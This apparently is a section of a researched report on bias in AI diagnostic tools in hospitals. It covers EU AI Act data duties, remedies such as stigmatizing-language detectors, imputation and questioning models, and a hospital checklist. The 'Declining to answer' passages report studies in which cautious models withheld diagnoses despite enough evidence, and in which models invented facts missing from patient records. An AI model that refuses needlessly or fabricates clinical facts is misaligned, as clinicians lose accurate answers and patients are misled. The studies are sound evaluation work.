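The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific about data. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Under the EU's existing device rules, that includes most software that informs a diagnosis. The Act separately lists AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk.

Makers of high-risk systems must check their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A maker that trained a model on one hospital's diagnosis codes without checking which diseases those codes omit would struggle to meet these requirements. The law in effect separates using race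 to audit a model from using it to make predictions, and makers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if nothing else will do, under strict safeguards.

Hospitals must also make sure that any input they control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. National authorities enforce the Act, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

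These duties do not yet bind makers of diagnostic software. Under the original Act, they were to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to August 2, 2028. Under a further Commission proposal, most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would be left to device law. For now, makers must follow the device rules, which require clinical evidence of safety and performance but contain no comparable provisions on biased training data.

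### One hospital and its tool

Suppose that in December 2026 a Texas hospital buys record software that includes the tool that misjudged the woman with heart failure. Until December 28, the hospital can insist on seeing the 31 facts about the model. After that, it will get them only if its contract requires them, so it should write that requirement into the purchase agreement and ask for the facts again with each new version.

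The tool reads notes that state age and sex, so section 92.210 requires the hospital to identify the tool and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not prescribe a method. A hospital that had compared recall for women and men and acted on the results would be in a good position if OCR investigated, unlike a hospital with no process. Texas law also requires the doctor to review the tool's output and tell the patient that AI was involved.

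The woman can complain to OCR that the tool gave her a lower probability of heart failure because clinicians had under-recorded the disease in women. That is a claim about sex, so the July change to Title VI does not defeat it. She would still need evidence that the tool performs worse for women, and the hospital holds that evidence, if anyone does. She may have a better chance of compensation through a malpractice claim against the hospital or the doctor who heard the crackles and prescribed steroids. She has no discrimination claim over the missing record of her diabetes, because it was missing only because two institutions did not share files, which could happen to any patient.

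Records that the hospital keeps can make such cases provable. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The public knows this only because Medicare kept the records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

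If the same woman had gone to a hospital in Lyon after August 2028, and the AI Act's duties had not been dropped by then, the maker would have had to check whether heart failure was under-recorded before selling the tool. The hospital would have had to keep the log of that night's 12% prediction for at least six months, which would have given an investigator time to find it.

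## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work?

A hospital whose diagnostic tool misses more heart failure in women than in men can try to get better notes, handle missing information more carefully, retrain the model, or change how doctors use its output. Researchers have tested all four kinds of remedy, but most tests measured an intermediate result, such as how closely software agreed with a human reader, rather than diagnosis. Most of the tests that did measure diagnosis used invented patients.

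### Getting a fuller note

In structured history-taking, every patient gets the same questions, from a clinician or from a computer before the visit. Asking "Has a doctor ever told you that you have diabetes?" would probably have filled the gap in the note of the woman with heart failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites several studies in which computerized questioning produced better and more consistent data than physicians' records alone.

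The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial at two centers in China. Before the visit, patients spent about 3.5 minutes giving their history to a chatbot called PreA, which sent a report to the specialist. Among the 2,069 participants analyzed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients rated communication higher with it (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). The reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the history alone may not explain the time saved. A shorter visit helps only if the doctor still reaches the right diagnosis. Patients who are too breathless to talk cannot use such a tool.

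Trained interpreters help considerably when patients speak another language. Glenn Flores and colleagues (2012) analyzed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Of the errors that professional interpreters made, 12% could have affected care, compared with 22% for untrained stand-ins such as relatives. The figure was 2% for professionals with at least 100 hours of training. Using trained interpreters adds salary costs and waiting time. They bring a wider benefit now than in 2012 because AI scribes copy many of the errors interpreters make into the note.

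Among remedies that add missing information, patients' own reports have the strongest evidence. In the study by Zink and colleagues, they improved recall for future diabetes. A questionnaire is cheap, but it can only recover diseases that patients know they have. Patients in the United States can also read their notes online and ask for corrections. These corrections help at the next admission, because the first night's prediction has already been made, and they probably help confident readers of English most.

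### Software that flags stigmatizing wording

The simplest way to detect stigmatizing language in a note is to search for words on a list. A second is to give an LLM the note and a prompt that defines such language, sometimes with examples. A third is to fine-tune a model on notes that people have labeled.

Two studies from 2026 compared these methods. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) used about 77,000 MIMIC-III notes, half of them containing stigmatizing terms about alcohol or drugs. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters classified 97.2% of the test notes correctly. For *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), clinicians labeled 1,015 short passages from birth notes at a New York hospital as stigmatizing, flattering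 or neutral. They also labeled 275 passages from MIMIC-IV. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories, and a perfect score is 1.

| Notes tested | Word list | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi: Boston intensive care notes | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Sethi: only those notes that contain a suspect term | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Sethi: all intensive care notes from a Wisconsin hospital system | 0.70 | not tested | 0.76 |
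| Landi: New York birth notes | not tested | 0.84–0.87 | 0.96 |
| Landi: Boston notes from many specialties | not tested | 0.59–0.62 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting in every direct comparison, but the prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest current LLMs might do better. Fine-tuned detectors also lose much of their advantage on notes unlike those they were trained on.

In Wisconsin, only 0.72% of the notes contained a stigmatizing term, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms outnumbered the correct ones. If the model still found about 98% of the stigmatizing notes there, an F1 of 0.76 implies that nearly two in three of its flags were wrong. However, an addiction specialist who reviewed 93 of the fine-tuned model's apparent false alarms on the Boston notes judged that ten did contain stigmatizing wording that the labels had missed.

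The scores of Landi and colleagues also dropped because the same word means different things in different departments. In a birth note, "difficult extraction" describes a delivery, while "a difficult historian" in a general hospital note disparages the patient. Clinicians judged more than half of the passages neutral, although the researchers had picked every one because it contained a suspect word. The score of a detector trained on the mixed Boston notes fell less when it was applied to birth notes, from 0.80 to 0.71.

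Small models without fine-tuning are poor at detecting stigmatizing language. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes. The best setting, with six examples in the prompt, classified 70.2% of the notes correctly. It caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged 52.6% of the others. Without examples, the same model missed more than 80% of the stigmatizing notes.

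Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*, reported that GPT-4 detected biased wording in emergency notes with 95% sensitivity. Its sensitivity would probably be lower in everyday use, because reviewers checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged notes, although GPT-4 flagged only 6.5% of all notes. The reviewers agreed with 84% of the flags and found bias in about 4% of the unflagged notes. At those rates, in every 100 notes GPT-4 would catch 5.5 biased ones and miss 3.7, a sensitivity of about 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a handful of missed notes. Two reviewers also gave GPT-4's suggested rewordings an average score of 9.6, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant much improved.

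Hospitals that use AI scribes need to check the note after the doctor has edited it. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed. Stigmatizing terms from a word list appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. The list probably overcounts, but it does so in both versions alike, so the rise is likely to be real.

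Changing note templates takes less work than checking every note. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* describes a safety-net system that is replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in its most-used templates and screening forms. Clinicians don't have to change their habits, but the new wording affects only the standard text.

#### Has detection ever improved a diagnosis?

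Detecting biased wording has apparently not been shown to improve diagnosis. The detection studies measured agreement with human labels, and none followed a flagged note to see whether the patient's diagnosis changed. A flag would change the diagnosis only if the clinician accepted the new wording and the next reader or model then decided differently because of it. Goddu and colleagues showed that neutral wording changes how clinicians treat pain, which supports the last step for human readers. The evidence for models is weaker, because Huang and colleagues found that having LLMs rewrite the notes removed less of the bias than longer reasoning did.

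*Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* is a protocol for ENGAGE, a system that would find and replace stigmatizing language in home care notes. It has no results. A hospital can still justify a detector on other grounds, since patients read their notes and about one in ten of those surveyed had felt judged or offended by them.

### Filling gaps with estimates

Imputation fills in each missing value, such as a laboratory result, with an estimate. The simplest method uses the average of all patients, and another uses the average of the patient's own group. A third, multiple imputation, predicts the value several times from the patient's other values and averages the predictions. Developers can also add a column that marks which values were missing.

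In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2023, first released in 2022), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that filling in missing values with a group's own average can be worse for the group it is meant to help than using the average for all patients. They also proved that no one can tell from the recorded data which method is better.

Suppose a hospital has 900 patients in group A, all with a blood sugar reading, and their average is 100. Group B has 100 patients, but only 50 have a reading, and their average is 160. The average over all the readings is 103. What value should the software enter for the 50 patients in group B who have no reading?

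- If clinicians tested only the patients in group B who looked diabetic, the untested ones are mostly healthy, with a true average near 100. The overall average is then almost right, and the group average gives 50 healthy people the blood sugar of a diabetic.
- If a computer fault lost half of group B's results at random, the missing readings also average 160. The group average is then right, and the overall average hides 50 people's high blood sugar.

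The hospital's database looks the same in both cases. Somebody has to find out why the readings are missing.

Jeanselme and colleagues then tested both averaging methods on real records. They used 67 laboratory tests from the first day in intensive care to predict which of 36,296 MIMIC-III patients would die in the following week. They assumed that the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The two methods performed about equally well across all patients, with AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.744. But the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients when it used the overall average, and a larger share when it used the group average.

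Marking which values were missing raised the AUROC of multiple imputation from about 0.74 to 0.79, which confirms that missingness is itself informative. But no method was best for everyone. The method with the smallest AUROC difference between Black and other patients had the largest difference between privately insured patients and the rest.

The outcome here was death, chosen because hospitals record it more reliably than diagnoses, and the inputs were numbers rather than text. The lesson about group averages should also apply to diagnosis, but the size of the effects may differ. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend investigating why data are missing, stating the assumptions made, considering whether the same kinds of data will be missing once the tool is in use, and reporting results by group under several imputation methods. The last step requires little more than computing time.

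A language model can process a note with a missing history without flagging the gap. Gong, Zhang and Jha (2025), in *Boosting Clinical Outcome Prediction with Context-Aware Feature Imputation and Disentanglement*, trained a model to estimate what a missing section would have contributed, using the sections that were present. Predictions improved on several standard data sets. Some missing facts can't be estimated this way because nothing else in the note hints at them.

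### Models that ask, hedge or decline

A question can recover a fact that no estimate can. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that chooses its questions by how much the answer should narrow the list of possible diagnoses. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible diagnoses and *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The system also treats related diseases as partly the same, so that telling two kinds of pneumonia apart counts for less than telling pneumonia from a heart attack.

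Suppose heart failure and COPD are equally likely, and breathlessness when lying flat affects 70% of patients with heart failure and 20% of patients with COPD. A "yes" raises the probability of heart failure to 78%, and a "no" lowers it to 27%. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the entropy falls from 1 bit to an average of 0.81 bits, so the question provides 0.19 bits of information. A question about tiredness, which is common in both diseases, provides almost none.

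This rule can neglect rare but important answers. In the earlier example of an unrecorded blood clot, a "yes" raises the patient's risk from 10% to 40%, but only 7.5% of patients would say yes, so the question is worth 0.04 bits. A system that ranks questions by average value may never ask it, even though patients with unrecorded clots need to be asked.

Wong and colleagues tested 469 published cases with simulated patients, using Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. When the model asked no questions, hiding the laboratory results lowered its accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and hiding the symptoms lowered it by 7.2 points. With all six kinds of information hidden, the questioning system was 26.9 points more accurate than a model that answered immediately, but only 5.7 points more accurate than one that asked questions without the entropy calculation. About four-fifths of the gain therefore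 came from asking questions at all. The system asked about nine questions per patient, and the simulated patients answered from a file that contained the missing facts. Real patients may not remember those facts, or may be tired of repeated questions.

Newer models vary widely in how well they question patients. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 31 models interview simulated patients in 333 clinician-written cases. The models had to ask about required topics, order the right tests and give a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.7% of diagnoses correct, but it completed every required step in only 29.4% of cases. The required steps reflect one clinician's view of each case, so a model could skip one and still act sensibly.

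The same benchmark tested models both in an interview and with a complete summary of the patient's history. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate in the interview, where it could ask questions and order tests, but DeepSeek-v4-pro was 34.5 points less accurate there. A hospital that tested DeepSeek-v4-pro on finished notes would badly overestimate its accuracy in interviews.

Offering a model more ways to avoid answering does not by itself make it safer. Yang and Wu gave Qwen 3.8 the same 200 incomplete and complete cases twice, first letting it only diagnose or abstain, then letting it diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. With the second set of options, the model avoided 14 of its 32 earlier wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of its 105 right ones. The rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed, because new errors replaced most of the ones it avoided.

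#### Declining to answer

Models decline to answer too rarely, and pushing them to decline more often means they give fewer correct answers. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, researchers removed key facts from medical questions, and clinicians judged that declining was the right response in 78% of the cases they reviewed. The model declined in 13% of the cases that called for it, and 71% of its refusals were appropriate. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested psychiatric cases in which the facts arrived one at a time. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, often diagnosed too early, and the more cautious models also tended to withhold a diagnosis when they had enough evidence.

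The wording of the option to decline also affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that when the right answer was not among the choices, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" more than half the time, but chose "I don't know" only a quarter of the time when that was offered instead. A supplier can therefore make a model look more or less cautious by rewording this option.

Giving the model the patient's whole record can make it more likely to invent missing facts. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about facts that were nowhere in the record. The models answered anyway in 0.6% to 11.7% of cases when given only the latest visit, and in 9.3% to 30.2% when given every visit. A longer record apparently gives them more material for a plausible answer. It also contains more true facts, so hospitals have to weigh that benefit against the invented ones.

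### Changing how the model learns

Four changes to training are meant to reduce bias. One is reweighting, which multiplies each patient's loss by a weight that depends on their group. If a group supplies a tenth of the notes, a weight of 9 makes it count as much as all other patients combined. This should help when a small group has different symptoms that would otherwise have little effect on training. Reweighting does not correct for missing labels. In the earlier example, where the hospital recorded only 60% of group B's disease, a reweighted model would still predict a 12% risk for patients whose true risk is 20%.

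The closest large comparison of remedies used chest X-rays. In 2022, Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods. Methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data, and methods that equalized performance between groups made it worse for every group. These results may not carry over to admission notes, but they are a reason to check recall for each group as well as the gap between groups.

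In the *Hurtful Words* study, adversarial training left most of the recall gaps between men and women in place.

Developers can also train the model on two copies of each note, one with "woman" and one with "man", both with the same label. This teaches the model that the word alone should not change the diagnosis, but it also erases real differences, such as the higher rate of urinary infections in women. If the labels are biased, this method makes the error equal for women and men but does not remove it.

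Corrected labels address that error directly. They have the best result of the four remedies, which comes from models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict illness instead of cost. They are also the most expensive remedy, because someone must recode charts or test patients, but they have to come first where the labels are at fault. Jeanselme and colleagues add that common fairness methods, including resampling, largely assume complete data, which admission notes never provide.

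### What deletion takes away

Removing judgmental or demographic text looks easier than these remedies, but that text may contain medical information, a concern the evidence partly supports.

Liu and colleagues found that deleting stigmatizing terms before training nearly closed the gap in F1 between Black and White patients on first-day notes, but overall F1 did not improve (64.2% before and 64.1% after). Precision rose by 3.9 points and recall fell by 1.0. With notes from the full stay, precision rose by 6.1 points and recall fell by 2.2. A hospital that mainly wants fewer false alarms might accept lower recall, but it is a serious drawback in a tool meant to remind doctors of a disease they have missed.

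The researchers' preferred method, deleting only the terms written by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues, raised the first-day score for Black patients to 68.7% and left the score for White patients at 64.0%. The score had originally been 3.0 points higher for White patients, so the gap reversed and widened to 4.7 points. Swings this large probably mean that the scores for Black patients are based on few deaths.

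Deleting a word that a model misinterprets can improve its prediction while discarding a real symptom. In one example, a man fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he woke. He later died. The model put his risk of death at 48%, and at about 60% once the word "combative" was deleted. Combativeness after a head injury can be a sign of brain damage, so the word should have raised the estimate, but the model had learned to associate it with lower risk. A model that correctly associated it with higher risk would have done better still.

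Other filters remove far more. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tests a prompt that reduces a patient's own account to clinical facts before the model answers. The prompt tells the model to remove any mention of waiting because of cost, of missing work, and of herbal tea or home remedies, so that the patient's income or culture doesn't sway the answer. But some herbal remedies interact with medicines, and a patient who waited four days with abdominal pain is at higher risk whatever the reason for the wait. Such a filter is safe only if it keeps any remedies and the length of the delay.

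Deleting mentions of race from a note fails because models can infer race from the remaining text. Joshua Minot and colleagues (2022) removed gendered wording from two collections of clinical notes and found that removing a low to moderate amount caused little loss in identifying patients' health conditions. The average result is reassuring but gives little information about the diseases for which sex matters most.

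Replacing biased wording with a neutral term that keeps the fact is usually better than deleting it. For example, "alcohol use disorder" preserves the clue in "alcohol abuse". But software cannot supply the reason behind a word like "noncompliant", which has to come from someone who knows the patient.

### Testing and using the tool in the hospital

Researchers who checked a widely used sepsis tool against patients' confirmed diagnoses found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases. Tests like this reveal problems hidden by a supplier's average score, provided that the hospital calculates recall for each group and uses a reference other than its own codes. In Yan's simulations, an audit against the hospital's own records made a change appear to improve fairness even though it had left one group's estimated risk too low.

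The main drawback of comparing a tool's recall between patient groups is the time it takes. To distinguish a recall of 80% in one group from 70% in another by the usual statistical standards, a hospital needs about 290 patients with the disease in each group. If the disease affects 5% of admissions and the smaller group makes up 10% of them, that takes 58,000 admissions, or nearly four years at a hospital with 15,000 a year. Most hospitals can check only common diseases on their own, and would have to pool results with others that use the same tool to check the rest.

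A tool that passes testing can still deteriorate, as NYUTron did on later notes. Monitoring should track calibration as well as AUROC, because calibration can worsen first. It should measure both by patient group and start again after each new version. There is evidence that tools drift, but not yet that hospitals which monitor them make fewer wrong diagnoses.

The tool could also show doctors which facts it lacked. For the patient whose clot nobody recorded, the screen could show "8%, or 40% if the patient has ever had a blood clot", so the doctor would know what to ask. The idea is plausible because the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues nearly always kept a right answer when they saw no support for the LLM's wrong one, but the display itself needs a trial. LLMs perform close to chance at spotting omissions, so the software would have to work from a fixed list of important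 facts for each disease. The list would have to be short, since the clinicians in Nairobi seldom followed even correct alerts in full.

### A checklist for a hospital

1. Ask every patient who can answer about past diagnoses and medicines, with a trained interpreter where needed, and put the answers in the note. Patients' own reports raised recall for diabetes by 11 points among people who had trouble affording care.
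2. Change stigmatizing headings in templates, and run any wording detector on the signed note. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians' edits added more such terms than they removed.
3. Test the detector on each department's notes before relying on it. The best one in the study by Landi and colleagues fell from 0.96 to 0.66 outside the specialty it had learned.
4. Ask the supplier how the tool handles missing values, and for recall by group under at least two methods. Jeanselme and colleagues found that the choice can reverse which patients the model misses more often.
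5. Delete key facts from some test notes and count how often the tool asks or declines. The model in *Knowing When to Abstain* declined in only 13% of the cases that called for it.
6. Check a sample of labels against tests or full chart review before trying to rebalance the training data. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected for extra care in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues.
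7. Replace judgmental words with the facts behind them instead of deleting them. Deletion lowered recall in both of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues.
8. Compare recall and calibration by group with patients' confirmed outcomes, pool the results with other hospitals, and repeat the comparison after every update.
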